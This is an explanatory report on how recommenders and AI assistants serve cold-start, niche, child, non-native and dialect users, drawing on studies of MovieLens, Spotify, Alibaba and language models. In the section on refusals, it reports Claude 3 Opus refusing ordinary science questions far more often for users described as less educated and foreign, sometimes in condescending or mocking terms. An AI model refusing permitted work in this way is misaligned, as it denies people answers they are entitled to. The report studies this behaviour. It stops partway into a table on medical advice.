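To estimate how much shoppers lose when the algorithm has less history, the researchers retrained Wayfair's algorithm with only the last seven days of each shopper's browsing. Its accuracy fell by nearly half, and it recommended popular products more. In their simulation, the value shoppers got from the site fell from $25 to $18, and the loss was larger for people who were sensitive to price and found searching difficult.

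Korganbekova and Zuber attribute the shift toward popular products to a lack of data on smaller sellers. Deleting everyone's older browsing history removes data about rare products as well as about each shopper, so uncertainty about the shopper can't be the whole explanation for the shift.

### Podcasts on Spotify

Holtz, Carterette and colleagues (2020) studied variety within each person's choices in *The Engagement-Diversity Connection*. They followed 852,937 Spotify subscribers in 17 countries, none of whom had ever played a podcast on the service, for two weeks in spring 2019. Each subscriber saw a shelf of ten "Podcasts to Try". One group saw the ten podcasts most popular with people of the same gender, age group and country. The other saw ten chosen by a neural network that used their demographics and music listening history. These people were cold-start users for podcasts, but Spotify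 already knew a good deal about their taste in music.

The personalized shelf raised the average number of podcast plays by 29%, and 36% more people played at least one. People who would have listened anyway played slightly fewer podcasts, so the whole increase came from people who would otherwise have played none. Those people apparently didn't find the popular podcasts relevant enough to try.

Holtz and colleagues measured variety with Shannon entropy, which is 0 for someone who listens to only one category, 0.69 for an even split between two and 1.39 for an even split among four. Among people who played anything, average entropy was 11.5% lower with personalized recommendations. Part of that drop might have come from new listeners with narrower tastes, since personalization also brought in new listeners. But the estimated drop was almost the same, 11.3%, for people who would have listened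 with or without personalized recommendations.

The result reverses when people who played nothing are included. Their entropy is 0, and there were fewer of them with personalization, so average entropy across all users rose by 21%. Personalization thus gave some people their first podcasts and made other people's listening less varied.

The measure is also rather crude. A podcast can have several category labels, and Holtz and colleagues divided each play equally among them. Someone who plays one podcast with four labels therefore scores 1.39, higher than the 0.69 for someone who plays two podcasts with one label each, in different categories. The researchers couldn't tell how much of the drop came from people choosing podcasts with fewer labels.

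The Spotify experiment measured what people played, not the variety of what Spotify offered them. The podcast shelf disappeared as soon as a person played or followed any podcast, so that first choice must have caused much of the effect. After the experiment ended, the differences shrank quickly and in some cases disappeared.

### Why the results are compatible

Suppose one newcomer to a podcast service wants only comedy and another wants only news. While the service has no history for either of them, it shows both the same ten popular podcasts, five comedy and five news. Once it has enough history, it shows the first person ten comedy podcasts and the second ten news podcasts. Each person then has ten relevant options instead of five, but sees only one genre. Together they see twenty different podcasts instead of ten.

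This matches the Spotify results, where listening became less varied for each person but about 6% more varied between people. It also matches the Alibaba results, where withholding data made everyone's pages more alike and less relevant. More data can therefore reduce the variety in one person's recommendations while increasing the variety across all of a service's users.

However, a newcomer's list isn't always varied. A bestseller ranking has no rule that favors variety, so it's only as varied as the bestsellers. On Alibaba's homepage, the bestseller list was mostly furniture and groceries, so some newcomers may lose both relevance and variety. The personalized pages might have been narrow too, with mostly clothes for one customer and mostly electronics for another, but the averages across customers don't show whether they were.

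The results also depend on what a recommender is compared with. Holtz and colleagues cite a field experiment by Lee and Hosanagar (2019) that found nearly the opposite of the Spotify results. Introducing a recommender left the variety of each person's purchases unchanged or slightly higher, and reduced variety across customers. According to Klimashevskaia and colleagues, sales of niche products rose in that experiment, but sales of popular ones rose more. Holtz and colleagues think the different algorithms, settings and measures of variety may explain the conflict. Another possible reason is that Lee and Hosanagar compared having a recommender with having none, while the Spotify experiment compared personalized recommendations with a list of popular podcasts. A recommender could easily spread people's choices more widely than a bestseller list does, but less widely than if they searched on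 their own.

### The case for starting with popular items

A popular item is often the best guess for someone with little history. In the MovieLens test, a generic list based on average ratings beat all three personalized algorithms for people with very few ratings. Items may also be popular because they are good or cheap, in which case a newcomer benefits from other people's experience.

Newcomers also need some reason to trust the recommendations. Klimashevskaia and colleagues note that a few familiar titles can reassure newcomers that the system makes suitable choices. Kluver and Konstan thought new users probably needed more familiar films than user-based filtering gave them, but more novelty than the generic list offered.

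Popular items can also help the system learn newcomers' tastes, although the most popular ones aren't necessarily the most useful. Suppose 90 of 100 newcomers have seen a blockbuster, and 85 of them liked it. Their ratings separate only five people from the other 85. An obscure film that five newcomers have seen provides ratings from at most five people. But if 60 have seen a well-known film, and half loved it while half hated it, their ratings divide them into two groups of 30. A service that asks newcomers to rate a few titles would learn most from films like that.

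The argument for recommending popular items is weaker when tastes differ. *Beyond the Stars* (Bohren, Hakimov and Santos-Pinto, 2026) reports an online experiment in which participants earned money by choosing products that suited them. When everyone had the same tastes, seeing other people's ratings raised earnings. When tastes differed, seeing average ratings left overall earnings unchanged but shifted money toward whichever type of consumer the early ratings happened to favor. A newcomer of the other type could do worse with popular items than with no ratings.

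## Do people with unusual tastes get better options by using a system more?

Using a system more doesn't reliably get people with unusual tastes better options. In tests on film and book ratings, people who favored less popular items had longer histories than people who favored hits, yet their recommendations matched their tastes less well. A longer history can give users more control over what they see, but in one experiment it did so only when they could change their old ratings.

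### Film fans with long histories

In *The Unfairness of Popularity Bias in Recommendation*, Abdollahpouri, Mansoury and colleagues (2019) grouped the 6,040 users in a public set of MovieLens ratings by the share of popular films among those they had rated. They counted a film as popular if it was among the 20% with the most ratings. The fifth of users with the smallest share formed the niche group, and more than half the films they had rated were unpopular. The fifth with the largest share formed the blockbuster-focused group, and on average more than 85% of the films they had rated were popular. The remaining users formed the "diverse" group.

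The niche group had rated the most films and the blockbuster group the fewest, partly because fewer than 800 films counted as popular. Anyone who had rated 1,600 films must have rated more unpopular films than popular ones, so the niche group probably includes both people with rare tastes and people who watch nearly everything.

The researchers trained four algorithms on 80% of the ratings and had each recommend ten films per user. They defined a film's popularity as the share of users who had rated it, and compared the average popularity of each group's recommendations with that of its past films:

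gap = (popularity of recommendations − popularity of past films) / popularity of past films

A gap of 0 means the recommended films are as popular as the ones the group had rated, and a gap of 1 means they are twice as popular. The niche group had the largest gap with every algorithm.

A follow-up, *The Impact of Popularity Bias on Fairness and Calibration in Recommendation* (Abdollahpouri and Burke, 2019), divided the users into ten groups by the average popularity of their films. This table shows how many times as popular the recommended films were as the group's past films:

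| Algorithm | Most blockbuster-focused group | Most niche group |
|---|---|---|
| SVD++ (a matrix factorization method) | 0.9 | 8.1 |
| User-based filtering | 1.3 | 10.2 |
| Biased matrix factorization | 1.1 | 11.6 |
| Item-based filtering | 1.5 | 13.2 |
| The most popular films for everyone | 1.6 | 16.7 |

These two groups are extreme and, on MovieLens, small. The measure also exaggerates the contrast between them. Suppose everyone gets the same list, and on average 40% of users have rated each film on it. The list is then 16.7 times as popular as the past films of someone whose films average 2.4%, but 1.6 times as popular for someone whose films average 25.6%. A system can therefore produce the bottom row while treating both groups the same, and the niche group's problem is that the system hardly adapts to them.

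A list of less popular films isn't necessarily a better one. On MovieLens, SVD++ had the smallest popularity gap for the niche group, but item-based and user-based filtering both came closer to the group's past mix of genres. On a second dataset, Yahoo Movies, SVD++ was the most accurate of the algorithms. It gave the niche group films that were about three times as popular as their past choices, but gave the blockbuster group films that were only about a sixth as popular as theirs.

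### Music, books and live services

*The Unfairness of Popularity Bias in Music Recommendation* (Kowald, Schedl and Lex, 2019) repeated the test with 3,000 users of the music site Last.fm. It compared 1,000 people whose listening overlapped least with everyone else's, 1,000 near the middle and 1,000 whose listening overlapped most. The popularity gap didn't clearly differ among the three groups, perhaps because the data included about 353,000 artists, compared with fewer than 4,000 films in the MovieLens data.

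All four personalized algorithms predicted least accurately for the people with the least mainstream tastes. On a scale from 0 to 1,000, the best algorithm's average error was 38.5 for this group, 37.3 for the most mainstream group and 30.6 for the middle group. The middle group had listened to about 715 artists each, and the other two to about 500. Kowald and colleagues suggest that these longer histories explain the middle group's better results. If so, more data does help, and here it mattered more than having mainstream tastes.

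The disadvantage for niche users was clearer with books. In *The Unfairness of Popularity Bias in Book Recommendation*, Naghiaei, Rahmani and Dehghan (2022) used ratings from 6,358 members of the website Book-Crossing. Niche readers had rated more books than bestseller readers but got significantly less accurate recommendations. Three matrix factorization methods did not generally tend to recommend popular books, so popularity bias isn't inevitable.

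It is also harder for a system to do well on accuracy tests like these when the user has niche tastes. Researchers hold back some of the books a person has read and check whether the system recommends them. A bestseller reader's held-back books come from a short list, while a niche reader's could be any of thousands. Lower accuracy may therefore reflect how hard the person is to predict, even if the system uses their data well.

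Commercial services may do better than the algorithms in these studies. *Exploring Popularity Bias in Music Recommendation Models and Commercial Steaming Services* (2022) describes a test with simulated listeners on Spotify, Amazon Music and YouTube Music, which found no good evidence that any of the services recommended music more popular than what the listeners already played. The largest shift for low-mainstream listeners was on YouTube Music, where average popularity rose from 52.8 to 58.0 on Spotify's scale, but this rise could have been due to chance.

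All of these studies compare different people at one point in time. None followed users with unusual tastes to see whether their recommendations improved as their history with the system grew.

### What drives the gap?

Mansoury, Duijvestijn and Mourabet (2023) looked for causes in the MovieLens data in *Potential Factors Leading to Popularity Unfairness in Recommender Systems*. The gap between groups disappeared when they grouped users by the popularity of their favorite genres instead of their favorite films. Only about 23% of users in the niche group for films were also in the niche group for genres, and about 25% were in the blockbuster group for genres. Many niche users may therefore watch obscure films in the two most common genres, comedy and drama.

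The researchers also measured how mixed each person's history was, from all hits to an even blend of popular and unpopular films. People with more mixed histories had larger gaps, and niche users had the most mixed histories. This finding may be more a restatement of the gap than an explanation of it. If a system showed everyone the same ten hits, the list would perfectly match the history of someone who had watched only hits, and the mismatch would grow with the share of other films in a person's history.

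An earlier study seems to conflict with these results. In *Recommender Response to Diversity and Popularity Bias in User Profiles*, Channamsetty and Ekstrand (2017) trained recommenders on MovieLens data and looked for correlations between people's histories and their recommendations. They found that the variety and popularity of the films in a person's history had little effect on how varied and popular the recommended films were.

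The two findings are compatible. If everyone's list contains items of about the same popularity, the people with the least popular tastes will get the worst match. Channamsetty and Ekstrand's result also suggests that atypical users don't get much less variety than other people, but that their lists suit them less.

### Children as atypical users

Children test whether belonging to a small group is enough to get worse recommendations. In *Impacts of Mainstream-Driven Algorithms on Recommendations for Children Across Domains*, Ungruh, Bellogín and colleagues (2025) compared children with mainstream users, meaning the age group that supplied most of the data. The children were under 18 in the film and book data and under 17 in the music data. These are the results for one matrix factorization method:

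| | Films | Music | Books |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children's share of the data | 2.8% | 10.8% | 2.9% |
| Ranking accuracy for mainstream users | 0.322 | 0.030 | 0.080 |
| Ranking accuracy for children | 0.292 | 0.038 | 0.106 |
| The same, after training only on children's data | 0.197 | 0.033 | 0.034 |
| Genre mismatch for mainstream users | 0.047 | 0.050 | 0.115 |
| Genre mismatch for children | 0.054 | 0.042 | 0.160 |

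Film recommendations were less accurate for children than for mainstream users, and the genres matched children's past viewing less well. For books, the genres also matched children's past reading less well, but the difference in accuracy wasn't statistically significant.

Children got better music recommendations than the mainstream group did, although they supplied only about a tenth of the data. They played fewer different songs, played them more often and chose more popular ones, but in films and books they chose less popular items than mainstream users did. So a small group can do well if its members like what the system already tends to recommend.

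Removing the mainstream data made this algorithm less accurate for children in all three domains, so some of what adults like evidently helps to predict what children like. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the child-only training sets were tiny, with 218 children for films and 266 for books. A system trained on data from millions of children might do better than either version.

### Why more data on one person may not help

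A recommender describes taste with a limited number of variables, and training favors the patterns that account for the most data. A recommender that uses matrix factorization, for example, can therefore fail to represent a person's unusual tastes.

Suppose 90 people like the same ten hit comedies, and ten people like the same ten silent films. The table has a 1 wherever someone likes a film and a 0 everywhere else. The model has only one number for each person and one for each film, and training minimizes the total squared error.

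With one number, the model can capture either pattern but not both. It learns the comedies because that misses only the silent-film fans' 10 × 10 = 100 likes, while learning the silent films would miss 90 × 10 = 900. It then predicts 0 for every film for the ten silent-film fans, so they get comedies if the service breaks ties by popularity.

Now suppose one silent-film fan watches and likes 90 more silent films. Ignoring the group's tastes now gives the model an error of 190, still far less than 900, so nothing changes for that person, even with ten times as much history. Enough additional people with the same taste would help, as would a second number, which would let the model represent both groups exactly.

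Real models use dozens or hundreds of numbers to describe each person, but people's tastes also follow far more than two patterns. People with unusual tastes may also differ from one another. If each of the ten loved a different obscure genre, each pattern would account for only ten likes.

Limited capacity is only part of the explanation. When a film has only three ratings, even a very large model has little data about it, and shrinkage will pull the model's estimate toward the average. The missing data is about the film, so one user can't supply much of it.

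### What a user can reach

The reachability test from Dean and colleagues can show whether a user who gets poor recommendations can change them. Let *r* be the user's current ratings, *M*(*r*) the set of rating histories the user could create with the changes the system allows, and π(*r*) the list the system shows for ratings *r*. An item *i* is reachable if *i* is in π(*r*′) for at least one history *r*′ in *M*(*r*). The smallest change that achieves this measures how hard the item is to reach.

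The allowed changes are either new scores for old films or, with the old scores fixed, reactions to a batch of new ones.

Some films can never be the top recommendation for anyone. Suppose a model describes films by two numbers, one for documentary and one for comedy. A pure documentary is (1, 0), a pure comedy is (0, 1) and a comic documentary is (0.5, 0.5). For a user with the numbers (4, 2), the model predicts a rating of 4 for the documentary, 2 for the comedy and 3 for the comic documentary. For any user, the prediction for the comic documentary is the average of the other two, and an average can't exceed the larger number. Someone who loves comic documentaries and is bored by the pure kinds will therefore never see a comic documentary ranked first.

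The general result uses the convex hull, the shape a rubber band would make if stretched around all the films plotted as points. A film inside the hull is a weighted average of other films, so its predicted rating is the same weighted average of their predicted ratings. Only films at the corners of the hull can therefore come first.

The comic documentary can still appear on a list of two, or come first after the user has watched one of the other films. Many models also add a term for how much people in general like each film. A film inside the hull can then come first for some users if its term is higher than the weighted average of the other films' terms. If the comic documentary's term is 0.3 and the others' are 0, a user at (1, 1) gets predictions of 1.3 for it and 1 for each of the others, so it comes first. The added term can put widely liked films first, but usually not films that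 appeal to only a few people.

Dean and colleagues tested models with 16 to 512 numbers per film on a larger set of MovieLens ratings, covering 10,681 films. For people who had seen fewer than 100 films, they confirmed that the smallest model could recommend about 60% of the catalog and the two largest about 99%. The true figures may be higher, because the test can miss films that are available. Films that failed the test tended to have fewer ratings and lower average scores.

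*Collaborative Filtering under Model Uncertainty* (Schmidt and Hahn, 2020) reexamined these film recommendation models, which differ in size, and treated them as about equally accurate because their typical errors were within 0.02 of one another. It also found that most films available from a smaller model were available from the larger ones, so a larger model mainly adds to what people can reach. A company that looked only at accuracy might not notice this difference.

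### How many ratings a user needs

A system may be able to rank a film first for some users but not for a particular user, whichever ratings that user changes. In a model that represents each user's position with *d* numbers, each rating the user can change moves that position in at most one direction. With two numbers and one changeable rating, the user can move only along a line, which may miss the region where a given film ranks first.

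Dean and colleagues prove that a user who can change *d* ratings can get the model to rank first any film that it could rank first for anyone. The rated films must differ enough that no film's list of numbers is a combination of the others' lists, so rating ten nearly identical Westerns helps little. The proof also assumes that users can give any score, however high or low, so some films may be unreachable when ratings are limited to five stars.

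Reaching a film may also take more effort for an atypical user. The paper gives an upper limit on the average effort, and this limit grows with the distance between the user's position and the films they could reach. Someone in an isolated niche is far from most films, so their limit is higher, though their actual effort may not be.

The same reasoning applies to cold start, when a newcomer hasn't rated anything. The simplest version of the model predicts the same score for every film at that point, so the newcomer's position depends entirely on the first few films the service asks about. Services usually choose films that people will probably like or whose ratings are informative. Dean and colleagues suggest also checking how much of the catalog the newcomer could reach by rating them. In a model with 16 numbers, 16 ratings guarantee full reach, one more than MovieLens once required. Schmidt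 and Hahn point out that Dean and colleagues didn't test any sets of starting films.

### Does a longer history help users steer?

Dean and colleagues examined 100 randomly chosen MovieLens users and the 1,000 films with the most ratings. When users could edit their old ratings, those with longer histories could reach a larger share of the films. That share rose quickly with history length at first and then leveled off. It leveled off early with small models, and people with long histories could reach more films with large ones.

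When users could only react to five new films, the trend reversed slightly, and people with longer histories could reach somewhat less because their old ratings limited the effect of the new ones. As a simplified example, suppose a system estimates taste from each genre's share of a person's history. Five documentaries make up a third of the history of someone who has already watched ten thrillers, but only 2.4% for someone who has watched 200.

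Five random new films gave users slightly more reach than the five with the highest predicted ratings. In a separate test with 20 new films, random ones also made it easier to reach a particular film. A system that shows people only what it expects them to like is therefore harder for them to correct.

In *Quantifying Availability and Discovery in Recommender Systems via Stochastic Reachability*, Curmei, Dean and Recht (2021) extended the analysis to systems that choose partly at random. In their model, a film's chance of selection is proportional to *e* raised to the power β*s*, where *s* is the film's score and β controls how strongly the system favors high scores. If β is 2, a film with a score of 4 is about 7.4 times as likely to appear as one with a score of 3. They calculated the highest probability of seeing a film that a user could achieve, rather than whether the user could reach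 it at all.

They then counted the films for which this probability was higher than a uniformly random pick would give. People with longer histories had more such films. The correlation was 0.48 before users did anything and 0.53 if they rated the next ten recommendations in the best possible way. For news, the correlation before any action was only 0.05.

The film result differs from the slight decline that Dean and colleagues found for reactions. This may be because the earlier study recalculated a user's position from all their ratings, while the later one made small adjustments based only on the new ratings, which gave old ratings less influence. The two studies also measured reach differently.

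The type of algorithm made a large difference. With matrix factorization, the correlation between a film's average rating and its availability fell from 0.87 to 0.57 when users acted in the best possible way. With item-based filtering, it fell only from 0.95 to 0.94. Users of that system can raise only films similar to the ones they rate, and the next ten recommendations tend to be similar to one another.

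Curmei and colleagues also prove that a small change to matrix factorization can make every film reachable without changing any current prediction. The change adds one number to each film and sets the matching number for every user to 0. In the earlier example, the documentary becomes (1, 0, 0), the comedy (0, 1, 0) and the comic documentary (0.5, 0.5, 0.71). A user who moves to (0.5, 0.5, 1) gets predictions of 0.5, 0.5 and 1.21, so the comic documentary ranks first. The user needs at least three sufficiently different ratings to control all three numbers.

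But the new number doesn't describe any real taste, so a user would have no way to know which ratings to change. Reachability has this weakness in general because it assumes that users know the system's inner workings and act on them perfectly. It measures what is possible for people, so it may not predict their actual behavior well.

Evidence from live services is scarcer. *Modeling Rabbit-Holes on YouTube* (2023) reports an experiment with automated accounts that watched only videos from well-known children's channels. The home page adapted quickly and settled at 44.7% videos for preschoolers, 12.7% for younger children and 1.2% for older children, with the rest for adults. Watching channels for older children led to fewer preschool recommendations, but no channel much increased the share of videos for older children. An 11-year-old might also get few recommendations for their age. However,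 the experiment tested only one kind of behavior, and YouTube may have had few videos that the researchers' software classified as for older children.

### Feedback and departure

Recommendations also affect the data a system learns from next. If it offers a silent-film fan ten hit comedies, picking one adds to the evidence that he likes comedies, but picking none doesn't show that he wants silent films. He may use the system for years without giving it much more information about his tastes.

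Much of the evidence for this loop comes from simulations. Mansoury and colleagues cite earlier simulations of repeated rounds of recommendations, in which popularity bias grew and accuracy fell. Results like these depend on how the simulated users choose. Simulations also typically assume that tastes stay the same, which may not hold for children, as Ungruh, Bellogin and Pera (2025) point out in *From Previous Plays to Long-Term Tastes*.

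Researchers have observed parts of the loop on live platforms. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) describes an audit of Twitter in which fake accounts with personalized feeds saw more popular content than fake accounts with chronological feeds. The audit shows that a platform can give popular posts more exposure, but because it used fake accounts, it can't show whether real people's tastes or histories become narrower as a result.

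Users can also break the loop by finding things elsewhere. MovieLens users can rate films they saw in a cinema or on television, which may be why the niche group had rated so many unpopular films. People on a service that records only what they watch there have fewer ways to break the loop.

People who get poor recommendations may also leave. In *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (2018), Hashimoto and colleagues showed how this can make a system worse for a minority over time. A system that minimizes average error does worse for the minority, some of them leave, and the system then gives even less weight to those who remain. The researchers supported this with mathematical analysis and simulations. They also tested an autocomplete system with real people, but they didn't track a minority leaving a live service.

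If atypical users leave a service faster than mainstream users, their share of its users can shrink substantially. Suppose a service gains 45 mainstream users and five atypical users each month. If 5% of each group leaves every month, the service settles at 900 mainstream and 100 atypical users. If 20% of the atypical users leave each month instead, their number settles at 25, and their share of all users falls from 10% to 2.7%. The system then has a quarter as many atypical users to learn from when predicting what a new one might like.

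The MovieLens data used to study niche users also leaves out people who quit early, so the niche users with long histories are the ones who stayed. They may have stayed because the recommendations suited them better than they suited those who left, or because they didn't rely on recommendations.

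## Do assistants give less to non-native speakers and dialect speakers?

Some tests have found that assistants give less to non-native speakers and dialect speakers, but the size of the gap depends heavily on the model and on what researchers measured. In the most extreme result, a 2024 model refused about 11% of exam questions from users described as foreign and poorly educated, compared with about 4% when given no information about the user. Another model in the same test refused almost no one. Some models have also suggested different restaurants depending on the user's dialect. The best-documented gap is in speech recognition, where errors can garble a request before the assistant ranks any options.

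### Biographies and exam questions

In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2026) tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and the small Llama 3 8B on multiple-choice questions from SciQ (1,000 science exam questions) and TruthfulQA (817 questions that target common misconceptions). They put a short first-person biography before each question and compared the answers with a control that had no biography. They ran every test four times.

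GPT-4 wrote some of the biographies. The researchers asked it for someone "very educated" or "very uneducated", and for some users they added that the person "speaks poor English". They adapted other biographies from those of real PhD students. For one test, they made pairs of biographies that differed only in education, with the same hobbies and very similar wording. These are the percentages of correct answers in that test:

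| Biography | Claude, SciQ | Claude, TruthfulQA | GPT-4, SciQ | GPT-4, TruthfulQA | Llama, SciQ | Llama, TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.6 | 78.2 | 96.2 | 81.0 | 88.7 | 44.1 |
| American, highly educated | 94.1 | 76.5 | 95.4 | 79.9 | 67.4 | 48.5 |
| Iranian, highly educated | 94.8 | 77.4 | 96.0 | 80.4 | 77.0 | 48.4 |
| American, less educated | 91.7 | 74.1 | 96.2 | 79.1 | 74.3 | 45.7 |
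| Iranian, less educated | 69.3 | 66.2 | 95.4 | 80.2 | 66.0 | 50.1 |

Claude lost accuracy mainly when the traits were combined. On science questions, it scored 26.3 points below the control for the less educated Iranian, compared with 3.9 points below for the less educated American and 0.8 points below for the highly educated Iranian. GPT-4 showed no significant differences. Llama lost accuracy on science questions with every biography, including the highly educated American's, but it mostly did better on TruthfulQA with a biography than without one.

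In a separate test of English proficiency, all three models answered significantly fewer TruthfulQA questions correctly when the biography described a non-native speaker. Claude and Llama also did worse for non-native speakers on SciQ, but the difference was significant only by a looser statistical standard. Accuracy dropped most for users who were both non-native speakers and less educated.

Foreign users did not always get less accurate answers. When the biographies were adapted from real PhD students, Claude answered 91% to 93% of science questions correctly for Iranian users and 95% to 96% for American and Chinese users. On TruthfulQA, it did better for the Chinese students than for the control. When the biographies described less educated users, GPT-4's accuracy on science questions fell by two to three points whether the user was American, Iranian or Chinese.

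The results also depended on the particular biography. Llama answered 67% of science questions correctly for one highly educated American but 89% to 90% for another, whose biography the researchers tested under a man's name and a woman's. Both people were highly educated Americans, so something else in the text must have caused the difference of more than 20 points. With so few biographies, it is hard to tell how much of any gap comes from the trait being tested and how much from the wording.

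This test measured relevant options, as defined in the first section. The user needs one correct answer, so a wrong answer leaves them with no relevant option. The cause was probably a learned association between certain kinds of people and certain kinds of answers. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that it came from biases in the training data and from training on human ratings, because raters who know little about a topic may reward answers that confirm what they already believe.

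Missing data can't explain the losses. Uncertainty should have been greatest for the control, a cold-start user with no biography, yet Claude gave that user more correct science answers than it gave most users with biographies. A biography, like a stated diagnosis, gives the model a label to react to, and real users might never describe themselves so plainly.

### Why refusals matter

A refusal is the most extreme form of narrowing because it leaves the user with no options. In this test, a refusal meant that the model didn't endorse any of the answer choices.

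Claude refused 10.9% of questions for less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6% in the control, 3.0% for less educated Americans and 3.8% for highly educated foreign users. GPT-4 refused at most 0.2% of questions for any group. Llama refused 2.0% in the control and 1.8% for less educated foreign users. Neither GPT-4 nor Llama refused more when given a user biography.

Part of Claude's drop in accuracy comes from refusals, which count as failures. The researchers also read the refusals and judged 43.7% of Claude's refusals to less educated users condescending, patronizing or mocking. Some refusals imitated broken English. Claude also avoided topics such as nuclear power, anatomy, drugs and the September 11 attacks with less educated users from Iran or Russia. Caution about misuse might explain why it avoided nuclear power, but it doesn't explain anatomy well.

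In an earlier, 2024 version of the paper, Poole-Dayan and colleagues quote a refusal in which Claude wrote that it could not answer confidently and described the terminology as "outside the scope of your life experiences in your small village". A threshold based only on confidence in the answer doesn't explain this refusal, because it would have withheld the answer from everyone. The correct answer to a science question doesn't depend on who asks, and Claude gave it to other users.

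A refusal has one advantage over a wrong answer, because the user can see it and look elsewhere. But a user who sees only their own chat can't know that someone with a different biography got an answer.

All three models are now old, and the paper doesn't measure how often current assistants refuse such users. The biographies may also exaggerate the effect, since language models tend to write caricatures when they imitate people. But the setup resembles an assistant with stored memory.

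### Poor English without a label

In the more recent *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) varied the English itself and told the models nothing about the user. They took real requests written in Chinese, mostly for help with writing, and had a language model translate them into English at different levels of fluency. They varied five aspects on a four-point scale: content, organization, vocabulary, grammar and mechanics such as spelling. They then gave 5,000 of these requests to 34 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download.

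The models didn't copy spelling and grammar mistakes into their replies. But a one-level drop in one aspect of fluency generally lowered reply quality by 0.04 to 0.14 points on a five-point scale. A drop from the best level to the worst would therefore lower it by about 0.12 to 0.42 points. For comparison, a model with ten times as many parameters scored about 0.21 points higher.

Some of this loss may come from missing details rather than from the writer's English. The "content" scale measures how relevant and well developed the ideas in a request are, so a low-scoring request may leave out information needed for a good reply. A vague request from a native speaker would have the same problem. The researchers compared pairs of requests with similar meanings. In these pairs, content, vocabulary and spelling still mattered, but better grammar went with slightly worse replies.

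The replies also resembled the requests in vocabulary and organization. Someone who asks for help with an email because their vocabulary is limited may get an email with a limited vocabulary. Such a reply is less useful, but this is only loosely a loss of variety, since the researchers scored whole replies and didn't count the options in them. Another language model assigned the scores, and its ratings correlated only moderately (0.55) with those of two human judges.

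### Dialects and restaurant lists

*An Investigation of Linguistic Biases in LLM-Based Recommendations* (Venkateswaran, Ang and colleagues, April 2026) tested recommendations directly by asking six open models to pick the best 20 restaurants from a list of 100 Indian and 100 American ones. The prompts gave only the restaurants' names and no information about the user beyond the wording of the question. The researchers used ten questions each in Southern American English, Indian English, and a mixture of Hindi and English, and drew new lists of restaurants at random.

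These are the statistically significant differences from Southern American English that the paper gives as averages:

| Model | Extra Indian restaurants, Indian English | Extra Indian restaurants, Hindi-English mix |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 3.8 | 5.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 3.1 | no significant difference |

Dialect had no significant effect on which restaurants OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b recommended. The smaller gpt-oss-20b, by contrast, recommended fewer Indian restaurants for the Hindi-English mix than for Southern American English. The Mistral result is less certain than the others because the paper's test statistic and p-value don't match, so one may be a misprint.

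The researchers ran the same test with 700 Walmart products in seven categories. When the question mixed Hindi and English, Llama 3.1 70B chose more sports, home, clothing and exercise products and fewer personal care and beauty products. The gpt-oss models' choices again varied least by dialect.

This study can't show whether dialect speakers get fewer recommendations, because every prompt requested 20 and replies with any other number were discarded. If a model had given Indian English speakers only 15, those replies would not appear in the results.

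The effect on variety depends on the original mix of cuisines. Suppose a model picks ten Indian and ten American restaurants for one speaker, but replaces six of the American ones with Indian ones for another. The second list has 16 Indian and four American restaurants, and the number of pairs of restaurants that differ in cuisine falls from 100 to 64 out of 190. But if the first speaker's list had four Indian and 16 American restaurants, the same shift would produce ten of each and raise the number from 64 to 100.

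The models had apparently learned to associate mixing Hindi and English with Indian food. Someone who writes that way gets a better list if they want Indian food, but a worse one if they want a burger. With no other information, Indian food might be a good guess on average, but the study had no real users to test this with.

The comparison also lacks a neutral baseline. One of the Southern questions asked for "down-home restaurants", and another for a "fill-you-up meal". Such phrases could push a model toward American food, so part of the gap may come from the Southern questions. Questions in standard American English would have helped separate the two effects.

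Dialect probably matters most when the model has little other information about the person, as it did here. When Gan and Dong gave models part of a person's history, also stating the person's gender or age changed the lists only slightly.

### Choosing the language of the answer

An assistant can also make too little use of what it knows about a user's language. *Do LLMs Speak the User's Language?*, by Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), covers bilingual people who mix languages in their questions. The researchers invented Korean-English and Chinese-English users and wrote chat histories that showed how well each user knew their second language. A user might, for example, ask for a simpler explanation or fail to understand an idiom. The researchers then gave the model a question that mixed the two languages.

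The researchers counted a reply as suitable if it was mainly in the user's first language. For users with native-level skill in both languages, the reply had to be mainly in the main language of the question. EXAONE 3.5, a small open model from LG, usually replied in the main language of the question, so only 2% of its replies were suitable when English speakers with limited Korean asked mostly in Korean. The figure was 19% when Korean speakers with limited English asked mostly in English.

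The researchers gave GPT-5.6 Terra, a 2026 model, a written rule for choosing the reply language, but it had to infer the user's profile from the chat. It gave suitable replies 63.2% of the time. Always replying in the main language of the question would have scored 66.7%, because that language suited the third of users who were fluent in both languages and was the first language of the other users in half the cases. When the researchers told Terra the user's profile, its score rose to 78.2%.

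The first score was low partly because Terra failed to work out the profile, even though the evidence was in the chat, and partly because it didn't apply the rule even when it had the profile. The models seem to have mistaken the language of one question for the language the user wanted for the answer. Extra training on such chats raised EXAONE's score from 63.7% to 85.4% for new users and new questions.

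The study measured whether the language suited the user, which affects how many of the options in a reply the user can use. If an assistant suggests five clinics in a language that someone reads poorly, that person may not understand how they differ.

However, the standard for a suitable reply is approximate. When 25 Korean-English bilinguals chose replies for the invented users, 70.6% of their choices met that standard. Someone who asks in a second language may be practicing it and may want an answer in that language.

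Answering in the user's first language can also make the answer worse. *The Masked Advantage* (2026) compares models' performance in English and 13 other languages on questions that don't depend on culture. Every model did better in English than in any other language, including Chinese and French. A non-native speaker may therefore have to choose between a better answer in English and one that is easier to read.

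### Wording and medical advice

Advice can narrow a person's choices by steering them away from an option such as seeing a doctor. Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Medium is the Message*. They took patients' messages about cancer treatment and health questions from Reddit, and changed details that shouldn't affect the medical advice. They added typos, extra spaces, exclamation marks, or anxious or colorful language, and swapped or removed the patient's gender. They meant the typos and extra spaces to represent patients with limited English or little experience with technology.

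Four models, including GPT-4, replied to the original and altered messages. The researchers recorded whether each reply recommended managing the problem at home, seeing a clinician, or getting a test or other medical resource. Models often give different answers to the same question, so the researchers also sent the original messages again and subtracted the changes that occurred even when the message stayed the same.

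These are the remaining changes in advice about managing at home, in percentage points:

| Change to the message | Advice that changed in either direction | Advice that changed toward self-care | Mistaken changes toward self-care |
|---|---|---|---|
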